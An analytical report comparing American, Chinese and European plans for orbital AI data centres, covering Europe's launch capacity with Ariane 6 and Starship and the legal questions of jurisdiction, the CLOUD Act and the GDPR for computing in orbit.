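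Starcloud has applied to the FCC for up to 88,000 satellites, but the agency has not approved the application. According to Riley, the company raised $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $2.3 billion.

$250 million is a lot for a company with one known satellite, but it would pay for only about 2.4 MW of data centre capacity, assuming that each kilowatt requires $50,000 for the satellite, $25,600 for chips and $30,000 for launch (20 kg at $1,500 per kg). That is about 6% of one module in Starcloud's design, which uses modules of about 40 MW each. To build even one, Starcloud would have to raise that sum many times over or wait for much lower prices.

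Starcloud planned to fly Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on its next launch, in October 2026, according to *Framtidens datacenter flyttar ut i rymden* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid. Riley's late-November survey of SpaceX's competitors mentions the funding but no second satellite, so the launch may have been delayed.

Starcloud is a more useful comparison for Europe than SpaceX. It started in 2024, the year ASCEND reported, and had a satellite in orbit less than two years later. It did not need its own rocket, chip or satellite factory, because it could buy a place on a Falcon 9 and an ordinary Nvidia GPU, as a European company could have done.

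### China

China has the most computing satellites in orbit. The company ADAspace launched the first twelve of its Three-Body constellation in May 2025, according to Colliander, who cites a Euronews report on an ESPI analysis. The company plans to have 100 satellites by 2027 and 2,800 by 2035, which would require launching nearly one a day for the eight years in between.

China's twelve Three-Body satellites have a combined computing power of about five quadrillion operations a second, according to reports of the launch. Starcloud's single chip, an H100, can do about two quadrillion a second of the simple operations that such figures usually count, which is about 40% of the total for all twelve satellites. The Three-Body satellites can exchange data by laser, which neither Starcloud-1 nor Google's prototype does.

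Much of the Chinese work is on processing satellite data in orbit, which makes it closer to Leonardo's constellation or AI-eXpress than to Starmind. China probably leads in networks of satellites that process their own data, but it has not shown that it can run large AI services for users on the ground. Coverage of China's "lead in orbital data centres" treats the two as one field.

Among other Chinese companies, Nayuta Space plans a constellation of 12,500 satellites called ALAYA, and Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan plans one of 1,000. Colliander does not report that either company has launched any satellites.

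#### The state's role

The Chinese government has made computing in space a national priority. According to ESPI, its approach combines central direction with state-owned and private companies and regional incentives. The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) plays a central role and also makes the Long March rockets, one of which launched the Three-Body satellites. China can therefore coordinate rockets, satellites and finance in a way that the EU, ESA and their member states cannot easily match.

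The largest figures are hard to check. China's state broadcaster CGTN reported a five-year CASC plan for "gigawatt-level" digital infrastructure in space, but the Chinese authorities have not formally published the underlying documents. Orbital Chenguang (Beijing Orbital Twilight) reportedly obtained €7.4 billion in loan finance in April 2026. Colliander calls this remarkably large for a company at such an early stage and advises the same caution. Loan finance can also include money that banks have agreed to lend but the company has not yet drawn, so the figure is not comparable with the half billion euros that Leonardo plans to spend.

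### The programmes side by side

The table separates satellites in orbit from those that are licensed, awaiting a licence or only announced. For Europe, it includes the two data-centre projects and the two largest in-orbit processing projects. "No figure" means the company has not published one for that programme.

| Programme | Satellites in orbit | Satellites planned | Computing power shown in orbit | Launcher | Money committed | Next dated step |
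|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Starmind | 0 | Up to 1,000,000 (licensed) | None | Starship | No figure | First AI1, 2027 |
| Blue Origin Project Sunrise | 0 | Up to 51,600 (applied for) | None | New Glenn | No figure | None |
| Google Suncatcher | 1 | 2 in 2027, then rack-sized satellites (announced) | One TPU at a time, under 1 kW | Falcon 9, then New Glenn | No figure | Two linked satellites, 2027 |
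| Starcloud | 1 | Up to 88,000 (applied for) | One H100, about 0.7 kW | Falcon 9 | $250 million raised in August 2026 | Second satellite, originally October 2026 |
| China: Three-Body | 12 | 2,800 by 2035 (announced) | Equal to two or three H100s | Long March | No figure | 100 satellites by 2027 |
| China: ALAYA | None reported | 12,500 (announced) | None reported | Not given | No figure | None |
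| China: Xingshu Tiansuan | None reported | 1,000 (announced) | None reported | Not given | No figure | None |
| Europe: Cisco and Thales Alenia Space | 0 | No number | None | Not given | No figure | First capability, 2030 |
| Europe: ASCEND | 0 | 1,300 blocks by 2050 (study) | None | A rocket not yet developed | €2 million for the study | Proof of concept, 2031 |
| Europe: AI-eXpress | First generation complete | No number | Image analysis on small processors | Not given | ESA support, amount not given | None |
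| Europe: Leonardo | 0 | About 20 (announced) | None | Not given | Nearly €500 million | First launches, late 2027 |

The American and Chinese plans add up to about 1.16 million satellites. Fourteen are in orbit, and only Google's and Starcloud's carry data-centre chips.

The French start-up ALATYR has also announced plans for data centres that robots would assemble in orbit, much as in ASCEND, but Colliander gives no date or budget. The European dates are not much later than some American ones. Thales Alenia Space hopes for a first capability in 2030, about a year after Google plans to launch its rack-sized satellites. However, the two dates are not comparable if that capability is only a few processors for satellite images.

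### What does Europe lack?

Chips are the easiest requirement for Europe to meet. Nvidia introduced its Space-1 Vera Rubin Module in March 2026 for any company that builds spacecraft. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) lists six companies that work with Nvidia in space: Aetherflux, Axiom Space, Kepler Communications, Planet, Sophia Space and Starcloud. Five are American and Kepler is Canadian. Kyber Galaxy may also go into other companies' spacecraft (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026). If the US allowed the export, a European company could probably buy the same computer as SpaceX. It would depend on an American supplier, as most AI data centres on the ground in Europe already do.

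#### Money

Europe could afford a demonstration. At the prices used above for Starcloud, a 1 MW system would cost about $106 million, or roughly €92 million. That is less than a fifth of what Leonardo is putting into its constellation. The first satellite of a new design would cost more because of the engineering work, but a large European company or an ESA programme could still afford it.

No European company could finance a fleet like Starmind, and SpaceX does not yet have the money either. To meet its 2035 milestone of 100,000 satellites with the AI1 design, SpaceX would need 12 GW of chips, which would cost about $307 billion at Forethought's price. The satellites would cost another $156 billion, even at the low price Deutsche Bank expects for 2029. Together, that is more than six times what SpaceX raised in June, excluding launch costs.

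Starcloud has a better chance of raising the money than a European company does. American investors put $250 million into Starcloud based on its one satellite and its plans.

#### Rockets and factories

Europe's biggest disadvantage is in building and launching satellites in large numbers. This matters a great deal for deploying thousands of satellites, because SpaceX launches its own at cost, but hardly at all for a demonstration, since Google and Starcloud both flew theirs on a competitor's rocket.

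SpaceX also has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, nearly all of which it built itself. Europe's closest equivalent is Airbus, whose joint venture with the communications company OneWeb built more than 600 satellites, mostly at a factory in Florida. These weigh about 150 kg each, less than a tenth as much as an AI1. Airbus has shown that a European company can run a satellite production line, but on a much smaller scale than SpaceX and partly in the US.

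Still, SpaceX's experience with Starlink does not guarantee that it can mass-produce AI1. The new satellite has to power and cool a server rack, and its cost depends on parts that SpaceX has not yet made in quantity. If the design needs major changes after the first flights, some of SpaceX's manufacturing lead will be less useful.

#### Customers

SpaceX and Google can each be their own first customer, because both run AI services that millions of people use. They could do some of the computing for those services on a satellite without persuading an outside buyer to trust an untested system. No European company both runs an AI service of that size and builds satellites.

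European projects have to find customers elsewhere, most likely defence ministries, which mainly need fast analysis of military images. An operator that designs its system for them will probably build something like Leonardo's constellation, which would not bring Europe much closer to competing with Starmind for ordinary AI work.

### Is Europe already years behind?

Euronews' *China's lead in orbital data centres risks leaving Europe behind* (2026) summarises ESPI's warning that China is racing ahead while Europe is still debating the concept. Colliander adds that ESPI sees existing European projects as limited in scale. ESPI's members include European space agencies and companies, which would benefit from the public investment it calls for, but the record supports it on this point. Europe had an architecture for a gigawatt system in 2024, before Starcloud had a satellite or SpaceX had applied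 for a licence, but has not tested any part of it in orbit since.

The plans would also widen the gap quickly. ASCEND's first step, 10 MW in 2036, would need 83 satellites the size of AI1. At the average pace the FCC's milestones require between 2033 and 2035, SpaceX would launch that many in about 15 hours. Each launch lets a company learn from failures that do not appear on the ground. If SpaceX keeps to its schedule, a company that starts in 2030 would begin learning from them three years later.

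Nobody yet has an orbital data centre that can serve customers on a commercial scale, and neither Google nor Starcloud has shown that it can sell orbital computing for less than the price of computing on the ground. If the first designs fail, Europe would lose little by waiting. It could even gain by waiting, because the hardware is likely to last only about five years. An early operator would have to replace its whole fleet at about the time a later one was buying better chips.

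The second case is stronger for now, but only for working hardware. Within two or three years, a determined European start-up could probably match what Google and Starcloud have flown. It could not match SpaceX's rockets and production lines in that time, and Europe was already behind in both before anyone proposed data centres in space. If orbital computing proves worthwhile, that gap will determine who can expand.

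The first AI1 will provide much better evidence than any filing. If it works, this one satellite will run more than 60 times as much computing, measured by power, as the Google and Starcloud satellites combined. The main test is whether it can run at its average load of 120 kW for months without overheating. If it can, SpaceX's lead will no longer rest mostly on plans. If it can run only in short bursts, as Google's prototype does, SpaceX will have to solve the cooling problem before its factories give it much of an advantage.

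## Could Europe launch orbital data centres itself?

Europe could launch a demonstration data centre but not a fleet of them. An orbital data centre of about 1 MW would take one to three flights of Ariane 6, the heavy rocket that ArianeGroup builds and its subsidiary Arianespace sells. One gigawatt would take hundreds of flights, but Ariane 6 is expected to fly six times in 2026.

### What can Europe launch now?

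The larger version of the rocket, Ariane 64, has four solid-fuel boosters and can lift about 21.6 tonnes to the easiest low Earth orbits. An orbital data centre would want a low sun-synchronous orbit, to which Ariane 64 can lift about 15.5 tonnes. The capacity is lower because this orbit is near-polar, so the rocket doesn't get the push from the Earth's rotation that it gets when flying east from French Guiana, close to the equator.

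New boosters have improved on this. Ariane 64 carried 36 satellites for Amazon's broadband constellation on 24 November with four of the new P160C boosters, according to *VA271*, a page from the French space agency CNES. It had carried 32 in February with the old boosters. If the gain of one-eighth also applies to sun-synchronous orbits, the rocket can now carry about 17 tonnes to them.

ArianeGroup's original target price for an Ariane 64 was about €115 million, or roughly $7,800 per kilogram for a 17-tonne payload. Actual contract prices are confidential and have probably risen with inflation. The target price also excludes public support. In 2023 ESA's member states agreed to pay up to €340 million a year to keep Ariane 6 in business, or up to €34 million a flight at ten flights a year. Orbital data centres need launch prices of a few hundred dollars per kilogram at most to compete with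 those on the ground.

Europe's smaller rocket, Vega C, is made by the Italian company Avio and flew three times in 2025. It lifts about 2.3 tonnes to a polar orbit, and one of SpaceX's AI1 satellites would use nearly all of that capacity. Avio meant Vega C to cost about the same as the earlier Vega, around $37 million, or $16,000 per kilogram.

#### Who has already booked the flights?

Amazon ordered 18 Ariane 6 launches in 2022. At least 13 must still remain, because the rocket had flown only five times in 2026 by the end of November and none of its earlier flights carried Amazon's satellites. European governments also aim to buy at least four Ariane 6 flights a year. The next one, on 17 December, will carry a European weather satellite, according to CNES's *VA272*.

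Arianespace wants to reach nine or ten flights a year. At ten, governments would use four, and Amazon alone could fill the other six for more than two years. IRIS², the EU's secure communications constellation, will also need launches for its roughly 290 satellites. The EU signed the €10.6 billion contract for it in December 2024, with service planned for around 2030. Thales Alenia Space hopes to have its first computing capability in orbit around the same time, so the two projects could compete for the same rockets.

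The rocket has not yet reached that rate. A fault in a turbopump, which feeds propellant to an engine, limited it to six flights this year (SatNews, *Ariane 6 Turbopump Anomaly Delays Launch Cadence*, 2026). Flights resumed on 24 November, and Parsonson expects the December launch to be the last of 2026 (*Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December*, 2026). Europe has no other heavy rocket to use while engineers fix a problem like this.

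### How many flights would one gigawatt take?

The calculation is simple:

flights = computing power × mass per kilowatt ÷ payload per flight

At 10 kg per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 10,000 tonnes and need about 460 Ariane 6 flights carrying 21.6 tonnes each. Both assumptions are generous. 3DTested reported that Musk spoke in February of "100 kW of compute power per ton", which implied 10 kg per kilowatt, but SpaceX's present figure for AI1 works out at about 14.3 kg. If that refers to the satellite's peak power, the figure for steady computing is nearer 18 kg. The table also includes 20 kg, used in the earlier cost example, and 40 kg, which is within Turyshev's range.

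| Mass per kW | Mass of 1 GW | Ariane 64 flights at 21.6 t | Ariane 64 flights at 17 t (sun-synchronous) | Starship flights at 100 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 10,000 t | 463 | 588 | 100 |
| 14.3 kg | 14,300 t | 661 | 840 | 143 |
| 20 kg | 20,000 t | 926 | 1,176 | 200 |
| 40 kg | 40,000 t | 1,852 | 2,353 | 400 |

The Starship column uses the investor Tunguz's figure for the fully reusable design's payload to low orbit. Starship would carry less to a sun-synchronous orbit, so the last column makes it look more capable than it would be. The table also leaves out volume, and folded solar panels and radiators could fill a rocket's nose cone before the satellites reach its weight limit.

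Launching a gigawatt of data centre capacity would take 840 Ariane flights, based on SpaceX's mass figure and the realistic orbit. At €115 million each, the flights would cost about €97 billion, nearly five times the EU's fund for AI gigafactories on the ground. At six flights a year, they would take 140 years.

The satellites would wear out long before then. If hardware lasts five years, an operator can never have more in orbit than it launches in five years. Six Ariane flights a year can lift about 100 tonnes, enough for about 7 MW of computing. Even if Europe used the rocket for nothing else, the fleet would stop growing at about 36 MW, or about 60 MW with ten flights a year. To maintain one gigawatt, Europe would have to launch about 2,900 tonnes every year.

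A one-megawatt demonstration looks much better. It would weigh 14 to 40 tonnes and need one to three flights, costing €115–345 million. Even a single flight would cost more than the satellites and chips, which come to about $76 million at the prices used earlier for Starcloud. But governments often pay more to launch on a European rocket, and a defence ministry might do so here. The blocks in ASCEND's design, however, weigh 35 tonnes each, which is far too heavy for Ariane 6.

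### Can SpaceX launch a gigawatt?

SpaceX cannot launch a gigawatt of computing quickly with the rockets it uses now. Its 165 Falcon launches in 2025 put 2,213 tonnes into orbit, according to Charting the Rubicon, a newsletter that compiled figures from the company's stock-market filing. That is about 17 times what six fully loaded Ariane 64s could lift to low orbit with the old boosters. At 14.3 kg per kilowatt, however, 2,213 tonnes would provide only 155 MW of computing. At the 2025 rate, SpaceX would need six and a half years to launch a gigawatt, even if it carried no other cargo.

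Maintaining a European gigawatt would therefore require more launch capacity than the whole of SpaceX had in 2025.

SpaceX's plans depend on Starship, which is still in testing. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight, as Wall (2026), in *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*, reported. TechSpot's *SpaceX's Starship finally reaches orbit and puts 26 Starlink satellites into space* (2026) gives its load, which was less than half of the 60 or so next-generation satellites that SpaceX has planned per flight. On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time. The booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm. SpaceX has flown used boosters twice, but it has yet to fly either stage again quickly, according to Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship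 after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*

Tom's Hardware reports that Musk wants to reach a launch rate of one gigawatt of computing a year by the end of 2027, then ten, then perhaps 100. One gigawatt a year would take about 143 Starship flights annually, almost exactly the number US authorities have approved or cleared. Starship has made four flights since May. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) cites estimates of 30 to 50 AI1 satellites per flight. At SpaceX's official average of 120 kW per satellite, that makes 167 to 278 flights per gigawatt.

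If Starship reached Musk's target of 10,000 launches a year by 2030, it would lift a million tonnes a year. That would meet his goal of 100 GW a year only if each kilowatt of capacity weighed no more than 10 kg. At AI1's present mass per kilowatt, the same launches would carry 70 GW.

SpaceX is very unlikely to meet these targets on time, and it warned investors that technical problems with Starship could delay its computing satellites. But SpaceX can miss the targets by a wide margin and still be far ahead of Europe. Ten full Starship flights would lift as much as Ariane 6 could in more than seven years at its 2026 rate.

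### How could Europe launch more?

The quickest way for Europe to launch orbital data centres itself is to fly Ariane 6 more often, but the rocket has only one launch pad. ESA's proposed €9 billion programme to launch European astronauts by 2036 could require a second (Parsonson, 2026, *European Crew Launch Capability Could Require Second Ariane 6 Launch Pad*). Astronauts would use some of the extra flights, and doubling the launch rate from ten flights a year to twenty would still support only about 120 MW of computing.

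#### Reusable rockets

Ariane 6 and Vega C rockets can be used only once. Europe's most relevant work on reuse is Themis, a test version of a rocket's first stage that is supposed to take off and land upright. ESA gave ArianeGroup €33 million for its initial phase in 2020, and ArianeGroup set up the first vehicle in northern Sweden in 2025 to prepare for short hops.

Germany's DLR is testing a winged rocket stage. Its demonstrator, ReFEx, is under three metres long and will steer itself back through the atmosphere like a glider. DLR has postponed the launch to May 2027 (Parsonson, 2026, *Launch of DLR's Reusable Rocket Stage Demonstrator Slips to May 2027*). In 2025, Avio signed a €40 million contract with ESA to design a reusable upper stage.

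None of these is a rocket that a customer can book. ESA's member states approved Ariane 6 in December 2014, and it first flew in July 2024. If they approved a heavy reusable rocket at their next ministerial meeting, expected in 2028, and development took as long, it would first fly in about 2038. SpaceX has shown that a company can go faster, but a reusable rocket is harder to develop than Ariane 6 was.

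#### The European Launcher Challenge

ESA is also trying to get private companies to compete. In July 2025 it shortlisted five for its European Launcher Challenge: Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg from Germany, MaiaSpace from France, PLD Space from Spain and Orbex from the UK. Each company can receive up to €169 million to cover both launches between 2026 and 2030 and the demonstration of a more powerful rocket. Member states pledged about €900 million to the challenge in November 2025.

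The companies' first rockets are small. Isar, which had raised more than €550 million by mid-2025, designed its Spectrum rocket to carry about one tonne to low orbit. The first Spectrum fell into the sea about 30 seconds after lift-off in March 2025. Even a working Spectrum could not lift an AI1, and a gigawatt would take more than 14,000 of them. Small rockets could launch test satellites with a few chips, and their makers may build larger rockets later. I would not count on these companies to launch an orbital data centre before the mid-2030s.

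#### The bid for Avio

On 17 November the Finnish company Iceye, which makes and operates radar satellites, offered €2.05 billion in cash for the Italian rocket maker Avio. Evertiq's *ICEYE bids €2 billion for Italian rocket maker Avio* (2026) reports that Iceye would invest another €1 billion in Italy over five years. Iceye wants a single European group that makes and launches satellites, as SpaceX does, according to trend.at's *Iceye startet Übernahmeangebot für Raumfahrtkonzern Avio* (2026).

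The bid for Avio depends on Iceye getting 66.67% of the shares and on approvals in the US and Europe, according to EconoTimes' *ICEYE’s €2.05 Billion Avio Bid Hinges on a 66.67% Holding* (2026). Avio also makes missile motors, so Italy has reasons to object that have little to do with satellites. The Italian government can use its "golden power" to block the sale of a strategic company or set conditions. *Milliarden-Poker um Avio* (2026) reports that the defence minister has warned Leonardo, which owns about 18% of Avio, against selling its stake.

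Leonardo executive Lorenzo Mariani was more welcoming, calling the offer a good sign and arguing that Europe needs large companies because space requires so much investment, Radiocor's *Avio* reports. He also saw a conflict with Project Bromo, Leonardo's planned space merger with Thales and Airbus. Bromo leaves out rockets but would compete with Iceye in satellites. SatNews' *ICEYE Open to Italian State or Leonardo Role* (2026) reports that by 3 December Iceye was open to a role for Leonardo or the Italian state.

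A sale alone would not add any launches. The €1 billion might, if Iceye spent it on production, but Vega C is too small to matter for a large orbital data centre. Avio's work on the Ariane 6 boosters is more important, because Arianespace cannot fly more often unless the factories make more boosters.

### Should Europe buy American launches or wait?

European institutions have turned to SpaceX's Falcon 9 before, when they were short of other rockets. Europe lost access to Russia's Soyuz in 2022, Vega C failed that December, and Ariane 5 retired in July 2023, a year before Ariane 6 was ready.

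| Mission | Customer | Earlier choice of rocket | Launch on Falcon 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid space telescope | ESA | Soyuz | July 2023 |
| Four Galileo navigation satellites | EU | Soyuz | April and September 2024 |
| EarthCARE climate satellite | ESA | Soyuz, then Vega C | May 2024 |
| Hera asteroid probe | ESA | Ariane 6 | October 2024 |
| MTG-S1 weather satellite | EUMETSAT | Ariane 6 | July 2025 |

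Buying launches from SpaceX was quick. ESA announced Euclid's move to Falcon 9 in October 2022, and the telescope launched less than nine months later. The launches were not always cheap, since the EU set aside about €180 million for the two Galileo launches. Galileo is a strategic system with sensitive equipment on board, so the EU also had to negotiate a security agreement with the US before shipping the satellites to Florida.

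These purchases did not make Europe permanently dependent. Galileo returned to a European rocket in December 2025, when Ariane 6 launched two more satellites. But in June 2024, days before Ariane 6 first flew, Europe's public weather satellite organisation, EUMETSAT, switched its MTG-S1 satellite to Falcon 9. It preferred a rocket with a long record to a European one that was nearly ready.

For a demonstration, the precedent favours buying a Falcon 9 launch if no Ariane 6 is free. Falcon 9's published price per kilogram to low orbit is a little over half of Ariane 64's, and the operator would learn years earlier whether its cooling and chips work. SpaceX is also willing to carry rivals' computers, as it has done for Google and Starcloud.

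Europe could not treat American launches as a stopgap for a large fleet of computing satellites, which may need replacing every five years. A Galileo satellite is built to work for more than a decade. If Europe still had no cheap heavy rocket when the replacements were due, it would have to use an American company to launch them or let the fleet shrink.

SpaceX may also have little room for large outside orders. Its own missions, mostly for Starlink, nearly doubled from 63 in 2023 to 122 in 2025, while customers' missions stayed between 33 and 45 a year. Blue Origin could also sell launches, as Google's order for New Glenn shows, but it too plans its own computing constellation. A European operator with a gigawatt in orbit would need to launch about 2,900 tonnes a year with companies that could use the same rockets to expand their own fleets.

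## Would orbital data centres make Europe more independent?

Orbital data centres would make Europe more independent only if Europeans owned and operated them. European-owned data centres on the ground would bring almost the same independence for much less money. A computer in orbit is still subject to national law, because the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it and the operator's home country can give the operator orders. The EU's draft cloud law requires servers on EU territory, so it may exclude even European satellites from public contracts.

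### What does Europe depend on now?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google control more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to European Commission figures in Propp's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). EU providers' share fell from about 29% in 2017 to roughly 15% by 2022 and has stayed there, according to Karniyevich and Fazlioglu's *The EU's proposed CADA*. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reported on 23 November that European companies and public bodies are turning more to local providers, but the three American companies still dominate.

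Europe also depends on an American company for satellite internet. Starlink is far larger than OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat, and the EU's own constellation, IRIS², is not due until around 2030.

Supporters of a European system fear that computing will go the same way. American cloud companies at least have buildings, servers and staff in Europe, where courts can fine them and governments could seize equipment in an emergency. The computers on a Starmind satellite would be out of European governments' reach, so if orbit became the cheapest place to run AI, Europe would depend on the US more than it does now. Colliander reports a narrower warning from ESPI that Europe risks losing control of its own space data, such as the images its satellites collect.

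ESPI's point holds even if orbital computing stays expensive, because satellites already process data in orbit. The broader fear depends on orbital computing becoming cheap enough to matter, and even in favourable forecasts that does not happen before about 2030.

#### When access became political

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two AI models made by the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not identify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

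The EU had to ask Washington, not Anthropic, for access to Anthropic's models. The EU's cybersecurity agency was among the users who lost access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic announced on 30 June that the US government had relaxed the controls (Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026)). In return, the company agreed to coordinate future model releases with the US government, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026).

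Propp describes two other cases. In February 2025, the US began sanctioning officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which cut them off from Visa, Mastercard, Amazon and Booking.com. More recently, the Dutch government blocked an American takeover of the company that runs the country's national ID system, because US authorities could then have demanded its data.

A European orbital data centre would not have helped in any of these cases. Anthropic would have had to disable its models on a French satellite, just as it did on servers in Frankfurt. The court's officials lost payment and shopping services, and the Dutch dispute was over who would own a company. Europe could protect itself against another AI cut-off by holding the model files and running them on computers it controls, but those computers could be on the ground.

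Starlink is a closer parallel to Starmind, because the satellites provide the service and users have no local substitute. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators, during talks over minerals, had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink. Musk denied the report. Poland, which pays for many of Ukraine's terminals, could not have kept them working if SpaceX had switched them off.

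### Who controls a computer in orbit?

A foreign government can interfere with an orbital data centre through its registration, owner, chips and software, launcher or ground links. European control of some of these does not remove the risk from foreign control of the others.

#### Registration

No country can claim territory in space, but under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object". A satellite is therefore a little like a ship on the high seas, which is subject to the law of its flag state.

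Countries already use this power. American patent law treats an invention used aboard a US-registered spacecraft as used in the United States. The treaty behind the International Space Station lets European partner states do the same for ESA-registered modules. This provision covers patents rather than data, but it shows that European states can treat a place in orbit as their own territory for a particular law.

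Only a "launching state" can register a satellite. The Registration Convention of 1975 defines this as a country that launches the satellite or arranges the launch, or whose territory or launch site the rocket uses. If several countries qualify, they agree on which will register it. So a French operator that buys a Falcon 9 launch from Florida can have its satellite registered in France, and the use of an American rocket does not by itself give the US jurisdiction over the computer on board.

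#### Ownership

Registration does not protect data from a government that has power over the operator. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can make a provider hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. The law applies if the company is under US jurisdiction and can get at the data, so moving a server from Dublin to orbit would not exempt the company.

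The law lets officials obtain a provider's files only with a legal order in a criminal investigation. The EU and the US began negotiating a common procedure for requesting files in 2019, but Propp reports that the talks have stalled.

European ownership reduces this exposure but does not end it. Propp notes that the French cloud company OVH complies with the CLOUD Act, and that Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data. Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can also compel companies to produce evidence held abroad. Thales and Leonardo, the owners of Thales Alenia Space, both have large American businesses, which would give the US government some influence even over a satellite with no American owner.

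A European project can also be financed from abroad. *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026) describes a consortium based in France but financed by the United Arab Emirates. The consortium plans 50 observation satellites with AI on board, and users would choose AI models from a store in orbit. Whether this would make Europe more independent depends on what rights the financiers get in return, such as board votes or priority use of the satellites.

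#### Chips and software

Nvidia and other American companies design nearly all the chips that a European orbital data centre would probably use. In November the US Commerce Department introduced another rule on selling AI chips to data centres abroad. It restricts sales in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for sales in five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The US government could extend such a rule to other buyers.

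Thales Alenia Space has run into American export rules before. It used to sell satellites that it said contained no parts subject to US arms-export controls, so that Chinese rockets could launch them. SpaceNews reported in 2013 that the company had dropped the product line after the US government decided that some of the American parts were covered.

Data centres on the ground use the same chips, but they could withstand an embargo for longer because technicians could keep old machines running with spare parts. Without replacements, an orbital data centre would lose about half its capacity in eight years, even if every satellite stayed in orbit that long. This estimate uses the rates of chip failure and solar-cell ageing that Forethought assumes.

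Software is a more immediate risk than chips because a supplier can withdraw a licence or stop security updates overnight. The AI model may also be American, as European users found in June.

#### Launches, ground stations and links

A launch provider has power over a satellite only until the satellite reaches orbit, but an operator that has to keep replacing its satellites would still depend on the provider.

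An orbital data centre would depend on ground stations every day. Whoever holds the encryption keys for a satellite's command link can point the satellite, reprogram it or switch it off. A European operator would need to keep those keys itself and use ground stations in friendly countries. The far north is the best place for these stations because satellites in near-polar orbits pass over it almost every time they circle the Earth. Sweden has a large station near Kiruna.

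Customers' data needs a separate route. Starlink's lasers would be the quickest way to connect a European satellite to the ground, but SpaceX could refuse to carry the traffic. IRIS² might eventually offer a European alternative if it has enough capacity. Until then, European satellites could send data directly to ground stations, but each satellite would have only a few minutes of contact at a time.

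### Does EU data-protection law apply in orbit?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in orbit, because it covers any processing connected with a company's activities in the EU, wherever the processing happens. It also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A hospital in Lyon would therefore have the same duties to its patients whether it used a server in Paris or on a satellite.

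Orbital data centres would be harder to inspect. Data-protection authorities have the right to examine a company's premises and equipment, but their inspectors cannot visit a satellite, so they would have to rely on the operator's records and on tests over the satellite's links.

Lawyers can disagree about whether sending personal data to a satellite counts as a transfer abroad. The GDPR restricts transfers to a "third country", one outside the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area. Outer space is not a country, so on a literal reading the restrictions do not apply, and a company could send medical records to any satellite without the usual safeguards.

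That reading would defeat the purpose of the rules, which is to stop people losing their protection when their data leaves Europe. An alternative is to treat each satellite as part of the country that registers it. A French satellite would then count as French territory and a Starmind satellite as US territory. This fits Article VIII, but having jurisdiction over an object does not make it territory, and the GDPR does not mention satellite registers.

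The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has published guidelines that suggest a more practical test. They treat data as transferred if one organization passes it to a separate organization in a third country, so the recipient's location is what counts. A French company would be transferring data to the US if it used SpaceX's satellite, but not if it used its own. The board did not write the guidelines with satellites in mind, and the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

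Even this test leaves difficult cases. Suppose a French operator's satellite sends results to a station in Chile that a local contractor runs. The operator has probably made a transfer if the contractor can read the data, but lawyers could argue either way if the contractor only passes on encrypted data.

### What if a European customer used Starmind?

Suppose a health insurer in Lyon buys time on Starmind from SpaceX to summarize its customers' medical claims with an AI model. The claims would travel to a SpaceX ground station, up to a satellite and back down through Starlink. The US would have jurisdiction over the satellite because SpaceX would register it there, and over SpaceX because it is an American company. The chips are Nvidia's, and SpaceX would run the rocket, the links and probably the software.

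Selling the service through an Irish subsidiary would give the insurer a European company to sue, but American authorities could still order the parent company to hand over the data if it had access to it.

The insurer could probably use Starmind lawfully today if SpaceX has certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU has decided that American companies which do so protect personal data adequately. The Court of Justice struck down the framework's predecessor in the 2020 Schrems II case because of American surveillance. If it struck down this framework too, the insurer would struggle to use Starmind lawfully. After Schrems II, the European Data Protection Board said it could not envisage an effective technical safeguard when a cloud provider needs to read data to process it and the provider's government has excessive powers to access that data.

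Encryption protects the claims on their way up and down, but the chip has to decrypt them to do its work. Some Nvidia chips can prevent the operator from reading data while they process it, which would make it harder for SpaceX to comply with a demand for the insurer's data. The insurer would then have to trust Nvidia, and SpaceX could still switch the service off.

All of this is also true of an American cloud service on the ground. The main difference is that Europe could do more in a crisis if the data were on the ground. If Washington ordered Microsoft to stop serving a European hospital, the hospital's data might be on servers in the Netherlands, and a Dutch court could order Microsoft to return it. With Starmind, the only copy in use might be in orbit, out of reach. An insurer that used the satellites only to answer requests and kept its records in France would lose the service in such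 a dispute but keep its data.

### Does an American partner defeat the purpose?

The system that Cisco and Thales Alenia Space plan to design would reduce some of these risks, but the companies have not announced who would own or operate it. The table compares it with Starmind and with a European-owned data centre on the ground.

| What someone must control | Starmind | Cisco and Thales Alenia Space | European-owned data centre on the ground |
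|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction over the computer | US | Not announced; probably France or Italy | EU country |
| Owner and operator | SpaceX | Not announced | European company |
| AI chips | Nvidia | Not announced; probably American | Usually American |
| Network equipment | SpaceX | Cisco | Operator's choice |
| Launch | SpaceX | Not announced | None needed |
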